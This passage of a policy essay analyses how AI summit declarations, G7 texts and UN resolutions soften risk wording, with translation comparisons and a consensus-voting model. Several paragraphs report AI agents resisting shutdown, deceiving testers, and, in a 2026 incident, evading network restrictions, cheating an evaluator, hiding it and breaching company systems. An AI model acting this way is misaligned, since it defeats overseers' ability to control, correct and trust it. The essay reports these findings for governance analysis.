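The adjective "potential" remains, although it suits a risk and hardly makes sense for a security aspect, which a technology either has or doesn't have. This suggests that somebody started from the Bletchley sentence and replaced "risks" without adjusting the word before it. There seems to be no published draft to confirm this.

Unlike "important", "urgent" implies that delay will make things worse. "Remains" can be read generously, as a sign that the governments stood by the work they had begun at Bletchley, but it also presents that work as routine.

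The verb also became weaker, since to affirm something is to declare it true, which is more than noting it. In New Delhi the governments also put the point in an introductory phrase and applied their main verb, "recognize", instead to security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

Judged against that list, the sentence is not a warning, because the governments mention no harm. They mention understanding but don't say who should provide it. In the next paragraph they recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform that collects tools, benchmarks and good practice, which might help researchers a little. They do not call for delay, and "appropriate policy frameworks" could include strict laws. Still, a government that wanted to leave safety to companies while it waited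 for better evidence could sign this sentence without changing what it does.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the weaker wording in the New Delhi text, as did the European Union. Those 26 countries could have proposed the Bletchley sentence again as agreed language, but 60 of the other countries on the New Delhi list had never accepted it, and some of the 26 had changed governments since 2023.

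### What uncertainty does not excuse

Environmental negotiators dealt with a similar problem at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. In Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they would not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

In a single sentence of Principle 15, the Rio governments admitted that they lacked certainty and agreed not to use this as a reason for delay. A state can still object that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious. It can also object that it lacks the means, because the principle applies to states "according to their capabilities".

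An equivalent for AI might read: "Where AI systems threaten serious or irreversible harm, governments shall not use incomplete understanding as a reason for postponing cost-effective safeguards." None of the main summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi appears to contain anything like it. The Bletchley governments did accept that serious harm was possible and that the capabilities behind it were not fully understood. They called for more understanding but did not say whether the lack of it could justify postponing safeguards.

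UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI may be the negotiated text closest to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It calls for risk assessment and preventive measures where harm to people, society or the environment is possible. Both texts share the idea that possible harm is enough to justify action, but the recommendation does not expressly rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

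Some governments may have good reasons to avoid such a clause. Many expect AI to improve medicine and raise incomes, so for them delay would also cause harm. They might also fear that others would invoke a precautionary clause against any product with unknown effects, which would include nearly every new model. Including the words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective" would ease part of this worry. Governments would then have to argue about whether a particular danger was serious, and one that thought loss of control was science fiction could sign the clause and say it never applied.

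### "Possible" risks in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly acted much as Principle 15 recommends, without stating the principle. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), concerns the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", the networks through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders.

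The title starts with "possible", and the preamble has many similar hedges, including four before the word "risk" in the passage on human control. The Assembly is concerned about "the possibility" that AI-driven decision-making "could" reduce human control and oversight. This would increase "the possibility" of distorted decisions and leave people less time to respond, which "could" raise the risk of accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

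The Assembly hedged only about the consequences, which it called "possible risks". It stated without qualification that countries had started to integrate AI into weapons and other military systems, and that AI has "inherent technical limitations". It also named the feared consequences plainly, including reduced human control and "serious and catastrophic outcomes" such as the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

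In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "Demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over these systems until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. "Demands" is stronger than "urges" or "calls upon", although a General Assembly resolution is still only a recommendation. The Assembly therefore treated "possible" as a warning, and demanded safeguards without first asking for proof that AI would cause a nuclear accident.

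The text is less demanding about how nuclear-armed states should comply. It urges those that haven't done so to publish policies affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It also asks them to report on these measures, but voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

The Assembly could be this firm partly because it voted. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the earlier vote, in the committee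 that handles disarmament, was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. So the governments that would have to meet its demand did not accept it, and a consensus text with the same wording would have failed.

These governments probably objected to the scope of the resolution's demand and its references to disarmament, rather than to its hedged description of the risk. The United States and China had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and Britain had made a similar statement. The resolution takes note of both. The American and Chinese affirmation covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the resolution's demand covers the whole command, control and communications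 system. The resolution also refers repeatedly to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and these governments generally resist such references in UN texts.

On the same day, 167 countries voted for a broader resolution on military AI, in which the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. Russia and the United States also opposed that resolution, but France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. Although both resolutions concern AI and international security, the nuclear text received about 50 fewer votes, presumably because of its subject and its demand, since governments have little reason to object to the word "possible".

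The Assembly also put "possible risks" on the provisional agenda of its next session, under the same title. Delegates can now reuse the phrase each year as agreed language, even if the risks become more than possible.

### What the scientists knew in 2026

When governments call a risk "not fully understood" and scientists don't fully understand it either, the phrase is accurate rather than euphemistic. Readers can use the scientific reports of 2026 to check how much of the uncertainty was real.

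The International AI Safety Report grew out of the study that Britain announced at Bletchley. Its 2026 edition, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and that models had become better at telling a test from real use. Its contributors disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were. The day after governments met at the summit, Bengio opened a panel on the report. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he acknowledged deep uncertainty and pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous AI agents as a change since 2025.

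The UN panel was more specific in July about what was uncertain. Members from every region, including China, Russia and the United States, broadly agreed on its preliminary report, although they served in a personal capacity and none had to endorse every point. They treated it as established that AI agents sometimes violate instructions, that some have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down, and that AI models can deceive people. They also wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control" over highly autonomous systems were lacking.

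The panel also described the risks from interactions among many agents as still poorly understood. It did not know how AI would affect work, because one study found falling employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The word "may" hedges this claim as much as any wording used at Bletchley.

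The panel's most useful sentence for comparison is "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel was unsure whether a disaster would happen but quite sure that a safeguard was missing, which is different from saying that people do not fully understand AI agents. It listed keeping agents controllable, and stopping them from deceiving the people who test them, among the "unsolved problems".

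In a diplomatic text, "not fully understood" can cover both what AI agents are able to do and how likely a catastrophe is. The phrase was fair in 2023, when there was less evidence of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown. By late 2026, scientists had a plainer way to describe whether agents can disobey and hide what they are doing, so if governments still used the phrase for that, it would be close to a euphemism. It would still be accurate for how likely a catastrophe is.

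Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, put the point about guarantees more strongly in an interview before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, whether by itself or through malicious users. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that "the cost of waiting is rising". When the report came out, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" and said "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026).

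Guterres overstated the case somewhat, since the panel left many questions open. The panel's mandate is also to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. But it rejected the idea that governments must know everything before they act. In a passage headed "Acting under uncertainty", it called governing under uncertainty normal and warned that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible". It added that most of the necessary instruments already existed and that the open question was how to apply them.

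In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems during the summer. According to its official summary, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel relied on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research.

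These events had happened, so the panel did not need "may" to describe them. It was uncertain about what would come next, and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might occur. The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that "these systems will stay controllable".

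The panel did not accept ignorance about a risk as reassurance, which covers about half of Principle 15. As a scientific body, it could not add the other half, that ignorance is no excuse for postponing safeguards, so governments would have to write that themselves.

The brief also drew an objection that applies to all such phrases. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They complain that the panel turned corporate misbehaviour into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes" and neglected ordinary liability. If they are right, a government that describes such an event as "not fully understood" is too lenient on the company, because people have long understood how to isolate a dangerous test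 and whom to hold responsible when the isolation fails.

The criticism is partly unfair to the panel. In its press release, the panel gave the "default interpretation" that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", then raised the more serious concern that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Both explanations can be true of the same breach. A government could immediately require better isolation and clearer liability while scientists continued to work out why the agents had tried to escape.

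## Positive words, changed names and silence

Governments can allude to a danger by describing its absence, without even calling it "possible" or "not fully understood". "We promote safe AI", for example, implies that AI can be dangerous but doesn't specify how. Readers of an AI declaration have no shared picture of the danger, so one may think of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and another of a system that nobody can switch off.

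"Safe" refers to the opposite of the danger, so it is not strictly a euphemism. It works more like an umbrella term, because AI could be unsafe in hundreds of ways and a government that promotes safe AI does not have to specify which ones it means.

Positive wording can be precise. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal of September 2026 demanded that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which clearly implies a risk of loss of control. "Trustworthy" is less precise, because "untrustworthy" can describe many failings besides a model deceiving the people testing it.

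The hazard implied by "human-centric" is harder still to identify, since AI that isn't centred on humans might serve shareholders, a government or aims of its own. G7 ministers attached an annex on "human centric" AI to a declaration in 2017, as Kraus recounts, and the G7 was still using the phrase in 2026. In 2025 its leaders wrote of a human-centric approach that could "grow prosperity", which hardly implies a hazard any more. The usual Chinese equivalent, 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*), was a Communist Party slogan about development in the early 2000s, so Chinese delegates had little reason to read it as a warning.

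### Where "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from

"Trustworthy" was common in European and OECD texts by 2019. The full phrase became prominent in July 2023, when seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House under the title "Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI". At the time, each word covered different promises. Under safety, the companies promised to test their models before release for dangers such as helping with biological weapons and copying themselves. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased models from theft. Under trust, they promised measures such as labelling AI-generated images and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

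On 30 October 2023 the formula "safe, secure and trustworthy" appeared both in the title of President Biden's executive order on AI and in the G7's Hiroshima code for developers. The overlap was no accident, since Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the G7 code was "built heavily upon" the companies' commitments. The following March the United States used the same three adjectives in the title of its resolution at the UN General Assembly. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that more than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed the text. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, so delegates anywhere could afterwards propose the formula as agreed language, and few could easily object to words that their own government had let through.

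The UN General Assembly also defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and the definition doesn't mention harm, attack or control. In ETO AGORA's copy of the resolution, these are non-military systems that are "human-centric, reliable" and have a list of other virtues. In the Assembly's French draft, the list includes "explicables, éthiques et inclusifs" (explainable, ethical and inclusive) and respect for rights. Developers would find it hard to test whether a model is inclusive enough to count as safe, though they can test whether it helps people make a pathogen.

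The purpose had also changed. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, quotes the aim as promoting such systems "to accelerate progress" towards the UN's development goals. In eight months, labels for three kinds of precaution had come to describe AI that is good for development. The resolution was about development, and its drafters may have thought everybody knew what "safe" meant, so this need not have been deliberate softening.

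### Safety, security and translation

In English, "safety" usually means protection against accidents and other harm a thing might cause, while "security" means protection against people who attack it. If a shopkeeper padlocks the emergency exit to keep burglars out, the shop is more secure but less safe. Similarly, a company could prevent anyone from stealing its model, and the model might still deceive the company's staff. Misalignment is therefore primarily a safety problem. "Security" also suggests national security, which covers weapons and cyber-attacks, so a text on "secure AI" may cover more than protecting computers from hackers.

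Many languages draw this line elsewhere or not at all. The table shows how official translators and one minister rendered the three adjectives.

| Language | "safe" | "secure" | "trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, UN resolution | 安全 (safe or secure) | 可靠 (reliable) | 值得信赖 (worthy of trust) |
| Spanish, UN draft | seguros (safe or secure) | protegidos (protected) | fiables (reliable) |
| Spanish, UN resolution as adopted | seguros (safe or secure) | no separate word | fiables (reliable) |
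| Russian, UN resolution | безопасных (safe) | защищенных (protected) | надежных (reliable) |
| French, Paris summit statement | sûre (safe) | sécurisée (secured) | digne de confiance (worthy of trust) |
| Japanese, a minister in October 2026 | 安全 (safe) | 安心 (peace of mind) | 信頼できる (can be trusted) |

In the UN General Assembly's Chinese title, 安全 (*anquan*) already covers both safety and security, so the translators rendered "secure" with a word meaning "reliable". Chinese readers learn that the systems should be dependable, but not specifically that they should be protected from hackers. The Russian translators kept "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" as three distinct ideas.

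The Spanish draft was titled *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial*, but the UN General Assembly adopted it as *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024). The English title had three adjectives throughout, so someone working on the translation probably decided that one Spanish word was enough for two of them. Anyone who compared only the Spanish versions might wrongly suspect that the missing adjective had been negotiated away.

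French only partly separates "safety" from "security". The Élysée's official translation of the 2025 Paris summit statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), uses different adjectives for "safe" and "secure" but translates "safety" as *sécurité*. French has a second noun, *sûreté*, but its meaning varies by field. In aviation, *sécurité* concerns accidents and *sûreté* concerns attacks, while nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for preventing accidents. The French presidency published the Paris Declaration of November 2026 in English as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the web address of the French version contains "securite" but not "surete".

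Translators can also slightly strengthen or weaken the wording. In the French version, "we commend the role" of the earlier summits became "nous soulignons le rôle" ("we underline the role"). "Risks of AI to information integrity" became risks that AI "pourrait" ("could") pose to it, which adds a hedge.

The Japanese formula comes from remarks by Japan's communications minister, reported in 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. His word for "secure", 安心 (*anshin*), describes how people feel. A system could give its users peace of mind without being secure, so the Japanese wording is arguably the softest of these translations.

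Officials who work in Chinese or Spanish might barely notice when an English text changes from "safe" to "secure", because the same word can translate both. The change is therefore better evidence about governments that draft in English, two of which also renamed their AI institutes.

### The renamed institutes

Shortly after the Paris summit of February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus reports that the institute also announced it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. A few months later the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and added the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments.

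The institutes' international network also changed its name. The United States announced it in autumn 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, but by May 2026 G7 ministers were calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. "Security" is at least close in meaning to "safety", but "measurement" and "evaluation" are activities, and the new name doesn't indicate what the members are measuring or why anyone was worried enough to start.

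The new names are a poor guide to what the renamed bodies do, though they are better evidence of which words the two governments wanted to use in public. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety institute would do much the same testing.

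Kraus describes a belief, common in some US Republican circles, that "safety" is itself often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender.

The suspicion had some basis. The companies' commitments of July 2023 listed bias and discrimination under safety, next to biological weapons. Kraus also finds misinformation, diversity and climate change in the G7's Hiroshima code, and these are the subjects that the Trump administration wanted removed from an American framework for managing AI risks. But people who included bias under "safety" generally did so openly. The word covered both social policy and loss of control, so it was not a disguise for either.

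If a European delegate insists on "AI safety" because she fears systems that escape control, and an American refuses because he takes it to mean content moderation, the text omits the term even though the two may not disagree about the danger. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Hersey, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, 2025). Two months later, the White House budget office directed federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" (Brookings, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026). The administration evidently accepted the word "safe" in domestic policy, and seems to have objected more to "AI safety" as the name of a movement and an international agenda.

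### From monitoring to noting in Paris

The signatories of the Paris statement call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on "AI safety". But they removed a promise to check on commitments made earlier.

Hersey quotes an early draft in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from those summits. In the final text they only "note" the commitments. Monitoring would have meant checking whether companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and perhaps embarrassing those that had not. Hersey says the drafters also dropped any mention of the work of the network of safety institutes.

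The 30 January draft that Transformer obtained already has the softer "we note" and does not mention the network. Hersey gives no date for the earlier version, so the change may have been made before or after Donald Trump took office on 20 January. That makes it hard to attribute the change to either the new American administration or the French hosts, who had their own doubts about catastrophic risk.

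In any case this was a weaker promise and an omission, rather than a euphemism. No phrase in the final text stands for "monitoring".

The wording that survived is also narrower than it looks. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy sent to EU delegations on 7 February, has a sentence on advancing "Trust and Safety", capitalised. Technology companies use that term for the departments that remove fraud, abuse and illegal material from their platforms. The only AI risks the signatories promise to address are those to "information integrity", which is a similar concern. A reader worried about loss of control could read "Safety" more broadly, since the next sentence praises Bletchley, but an official in charge of online content could sign the paragraph without thinking about that danger.

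### Two texts without "safety"

Four months after Paris, the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a statement on AI for prosperity that never uses the word "safety". "Safe" occurs once, in the title of a 2024 plan on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the world of work". The leaders' own formula is "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". The drafters therefore knew the older formula but used a different one elsewhere in the statement.

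"Responsible" describes how people behave, whereas "safe" describes the system or what it does. A developer can take every known precaution and still release a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The word "risks" also appears only once in the leaders' statement, where they acknowledge developing countries' concerns about "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". Those concerns are partly about missing out on AI. For other harms, the leaders want AI that "mitigates negative externalities", an economists' term for harm to people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. The term could technically cover human extinction, but elsewhere in the statement the leaders use it about energy.

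By December the new formula was settled G7 wording. A declaration by the G7 (2025) industry and digital ministers, in a copy that still has line numbers and a stray square bracket around a guest country's name, repeats "secure, responsible and trustworthy" and the phrase about negative externalities. "Safe" had dropped out of the group's standard description of good AI in about six months.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, from the AI Impact Summit, does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "safe". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Their sentence on deepening understanding refers to "security aspects". The published list of endorsers has 89 entries, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU.

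Little of this was settled at the summit itself. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a restricted copy of a "revised" draft dated 10 February, has the same heading and security sentence as the final text. Its list of endorsing countries still read "A", "B" and "C". Later changes mostly corrected spelling and grammar. If anyone removed "safety" from the declaration, they did it before 10 February, and no earlier draft seems to be public.

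Two of the seven themes India announced for the summit were "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the declaration, the corresponding headings are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". Both of the replaced words, "safe" and "inclusion", were out of favour in Washington. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, which had "Inclusive" in its title, but it endorsed India's declaration. India may have changed the headings to win American support, though the declaration's many references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" measures probably mattered at least as much.

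### Silence or a different agenda

These governments may, however, have been talking about something other than catastrophic risk. Brookings argues that the shift in focus from safety to the spread of AI reflects many countries' desire to take part in the technology and their fear of exclusion. In the UN's consultations on AI governance, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to the discussion questions in Brookings' later briefing. A minister whose country has few data centres and unreliable electricity may reasonably consider obtaining AI more urgent than restraining it.

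The change began before Trump was elected. Kraus points out that France was already planning its Action Summit by then, and that in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose models. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect.

A different agenda explains why a text is mostly about access and growth. It explains complete silence on danger less well, because one sentence on the subject would take up little room. The G7 leaders' 2025 text covered power grids, small businesses and girls' education.

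Silence about a danger is stronger evidence of avoidance, rather than lack of interest, where readers would expect the danger to be mentioned. The silence in New Delhi's section on secure and trusted AI therefore means more than the silence in its section on skills. A word deleted from a draft, or a changed heading, is stronger evidence still. If the danger was never in any draft and no delegation proposed it, lack of interest becomes the more likely explanation.

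Other texts that a government accepted can also help explain its silence. The EU endorsed the New Delhi text about seven months after publishing a code of practice under which developers should assess loss of control, so its silence at the summit was not a sign that it had stopped believing in the danger. No such comparison exists for many countries that had never joined an earlier safety declaration, and a focus on access is a good enough explanation for their silence.

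Later texts can also test whether governments dropped their risk words merely because they were busy with other subjects. If so, those words should return once danger is on the agenda again. They did return at the G7 in 2026, but the word "safety" did not.

### What returned at the G7 in 2026

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026 and made "Promoting Secure AI" the first main section of their declaration (G7, 2026). They recognised that AI systems "may introduce and be subject to certain risks". This wording covers both sides of the English distinction between safety and security, since a system that introduces a risk is a safety problem and one that is subject to a risk is usually a security problem. The ministers also mentioned misuse by "malicious actors" in cyber-attacks and in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. None of this had been in the leaders'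 prosperity statement a year earlier.

Their example of a danger that comes from the system itself was "design flaws". The phrase suggests a badly built product that its maker can recall. It would cover a misaligned model, but only a reader who already had misalignment in mind would think of one.

The ministers had no general objection to "safe" or "safety", since they used both words repeatedly in the section on protecting children online, but they described AI as "secure, responsible and trustworthy". The British government nevertheless uses "AI safety" as the first of four headings for the commitments on its page for the G7 (2026) declaration. At least one participant therefore took "secure AI" to include what it used to call safety, even after renaming its own institute.

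The G7 leaders met at Evian in June. France had given their working lunch with AI executives the theme "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. The joint statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website uses "safe" for passage through the Strait of Hormuz and "safety" for social safety nets, but applies neither word to AI.

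Risk words returned at Evian in a limited way. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to look further into the opportunities of AI and its "potential risks", including for finance. They also asked a cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate". They linked both requests to rapid progress in frontier models, which identifies the source of their concern. But central bankers are likely to interpret "potential risks" as threats to banks and markets, and the statement assigns nobody to consider whether people might lose control of a model. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) summarised the outcome as coordination on "the risks and opportunities" of advanced AI, which puts the risks first and drops "potential".

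The leaders also agreed on remedies. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a commitment to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Like the new name of the institutes' network, this wording covers how to examine a model but not what to look for.

The plainest G7 wording came on 20 October, after the summer's breach at Hugging Face. At an online meeting on the security of frontier models, the French chair issued a statement that listed unintended behaviour that could lead to loss-of-control scenarios, as 春夏冬 reports from the Japanese government's provisional translation. In May, the closest the ministers had come was "design flaws". The October text about "security" made the danger explicit, but a chair's statement does not prove that the other six countries would have signed the phrase.

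## What a soft phrase reveals about the governments that signed it

The French chair of the G7's October 2026 meeting could refer to loss-of-control scenarios because no other government had to sign the statement. Joint texts are usually milder, and readers often infer that the signatories had the same danger in mind and avoided naming it. That may be true, but the inference has several steps, and evidence for some of them is hard to get.

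### The usual argument

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The drafters had a plain term, such as "loss of control".
2. They replaced it with a softer phrase.
3. They did so to win signatures, and not because they disbelieved the plain term.
4. The soft phrase therefore stands for the plain term.

It is usually easy to show that the drafters knew a plain term. By late 2026, any negotiator on frontier AI has almost certainly come across "loss of control".

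To show that governments replaced a stronger phrase with a soft one, we need an earlier draft, as we have for part of the Bletchley Declaration. For most other AI texts, no early draft is public, or the one that leaked was already mild. People often skip this step and compare a declaration with what scientists were writing at the time. They then assume that the drafters removed stronger wording, though the drafters may never have proposed it.

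A government's motive for accepting a soft phrase is the hardest thing to establish. Good evidence would be a negotiator's account, the government's own statement at adoption, or its use of the plain term in its own name at about the same time. Even then, arguments about why "they" softened the phrase tend to switch from one government to another. For example, the host's officials may write the plain term, another delegation may ask them to remove it, and the rest may accept the change. If the host agreed only to win a signature, but the delegation that demanded the change thought the danger was nonsense, then the claim that "they" softened the phrase only to reach agreement is true of nearly all the signatories and false of the one that caused the change.

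The conclusion can also be wrong even when its premises are true. Even if negotiators replace "loss of control" with an umbrella term such as "challenges" only to win signatures, "challenges" still doesn't mean "loss of control".

A phrase might be soft for at least three other reasons. The governments may really disagree, they may want wording with a wider scope, or they may not believe in the danger. Each reason would probably leave different evidence.

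| Why the phrase is soft | What the drafts would probably show | What the governments would say alone |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | a plain term, later replaced by a milder one for the same danger | most of them use the plain term |
| Real disagreement | rival phrases in brackets | some use the plain term and others reject it |
| Wider scope | additions that bring in other dangers | they discuss several dangers, including the grave one |
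| Disbelief | no plain term, or one deleted and not replaced | they dismiss the danger or don't raise it |

Governments may choose a soft phrase because it covers more risks, an explanation that readers who worry about catastrophe tend to underrate. A country whose hospitals and banks run on foreign AI models might want "control" to cover a supplier switching off the service. Its delegate would prefer a broad phrase to "loss of control" without wanting to hide anything.

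All four explanations can be true of the same sentence, each for a different signatory. In that case, the governments did not all mean the same thing by it.

### As strong as the most reluctant party allows

The political scientist Arild Underdal set out a "law of the least ambitious program" in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of the north-east Atlantic. When all the significant parties must agree and they judge a measure only on its merits, they will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Including every country gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator".

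A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the word "catastrophic" stays in a draft only if all *n* parties accept it. If each party accepts it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the word stays with probability *pⁿ*.

Suppose first that each government would accept the strong word with probability *p* = 0.95. With nine parties, as many as the governments behind the Paris Declaration of November 2026, the word stays in the text with probability 0.63. With 29, the number at Bletchley including the EU, the probability is 0.23, and with 89, the number of entries on the New Delhi list, it is 0.01. A large group of governments will therefore usually produce a soft text even if nearly all of them would accept the strong word.

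Now compare a reluctant world in which *p* is only 0.5.

| Parties | Strong word survives, willing world | Strong word survives, reluctant world | Soft wording favours the reluctant world by | Strong wording favours the willing world by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.002 | 2.7 to 1 | about 320 to 1 |
| 29 | 0.23 | 0.000000002 | 1.3 to 1 | about 120 million to 1 |
| 89 | 0.01 | practically zero | 1.01 to 1 | more than a trillion trillion to 1 |

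With 29 parties, the reluctant world produces soft wording almost always and the willing world produces it 77% of the time. Soft wording is therefore about 1.3 times as likely in the reluctant world (1 divided by 0.77), so a reader who started with even odds should think that world only about 56% likely after seeing a soft text. Strong wording is overwhelming evidence for the willing world, because 29 reluctant governments would almost never all accept it.

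The figure of 120 million to 1 assumes that governments decide separately, so it shouldn't be taken literally, but the asymmetry matters. The survival of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the Bletchley declaration is far better evidence about the signatories than the absence of "loss of control". It only shows what they were willing to sign, though, and governments can sign wording they don't fully believe.

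Under the model, soft wording is also more revealing when it comes from a small group. On 31 December 2025, four members of the Security Council (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international peace. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, they acknowledged significant risks from AI's irresponsible use. With only four parties, soft wording favours the reluctant world by about 5 to 1. It is reasonable to suspect that these governments did not much want a graver word, or had not thought to propose one.

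Readers can't use the model to identify who objected, because one stubborn government and many slightly doubtful ones can produce the same soft text. If 28 parties are certain to accept "catastrophic" and the last has a 23% chance of accepting it, the word stays in the text about as often as it would if each of the 29 had a 95% chance of accepting it.

### Blocs, hosts, bargains and absentees

Governments do not really decide independently. EU members coordinate, allies consult each other, and a small delegation with no AI specialist may follow a larger one. If the 29 parties behave as five blocs, each of which accepts or refuses as a unit, the strong word survives in the willing world with probability 0.77 instead of 0.23. Soft wording then favours the reluctant world by 4.3 to 1, which makes it stronger evidence than before, while strong wording favours the willing world by only about 25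 to 1.

The host's control of the agenda makes soft wording weaker evidence about the other governments. If the host never proposes "catastrophic", the text will be soft whether or not the others are reluctant to use the word, so we learn nothing about them from it. Even if the host has a 50% chance of proposing it, soft wording is only 1.1 times as likely when they are reluctant as when they are not. The leaked draft for the 2025 Paris summit already lacked the grave words, so the final statement is poor evidence about the dozens of governments that signed it.

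Underdal's law holds only when parties judge a measure on its merits, and negotiators often don't. A delegation that dislikes "catastrophic" may accept it in return for a paragraph on funding for data centres. Suppose that concessions win over half of the parties that would otherwise refuse. Willing governments then accept the word with probability 0.975 and reluctant ones with probability 0.75. Among 29 willing parties, the word now stays in the text almost half the time. The evidence from strong wording falls from about 120 million to 1 to about 2,000 to 1. That is still strong evidence, but a single strong word in a text full of concessions deserves some suspicion. Bargaining can also remove a strong word, if the government that wants it gives it up for something it wants more.

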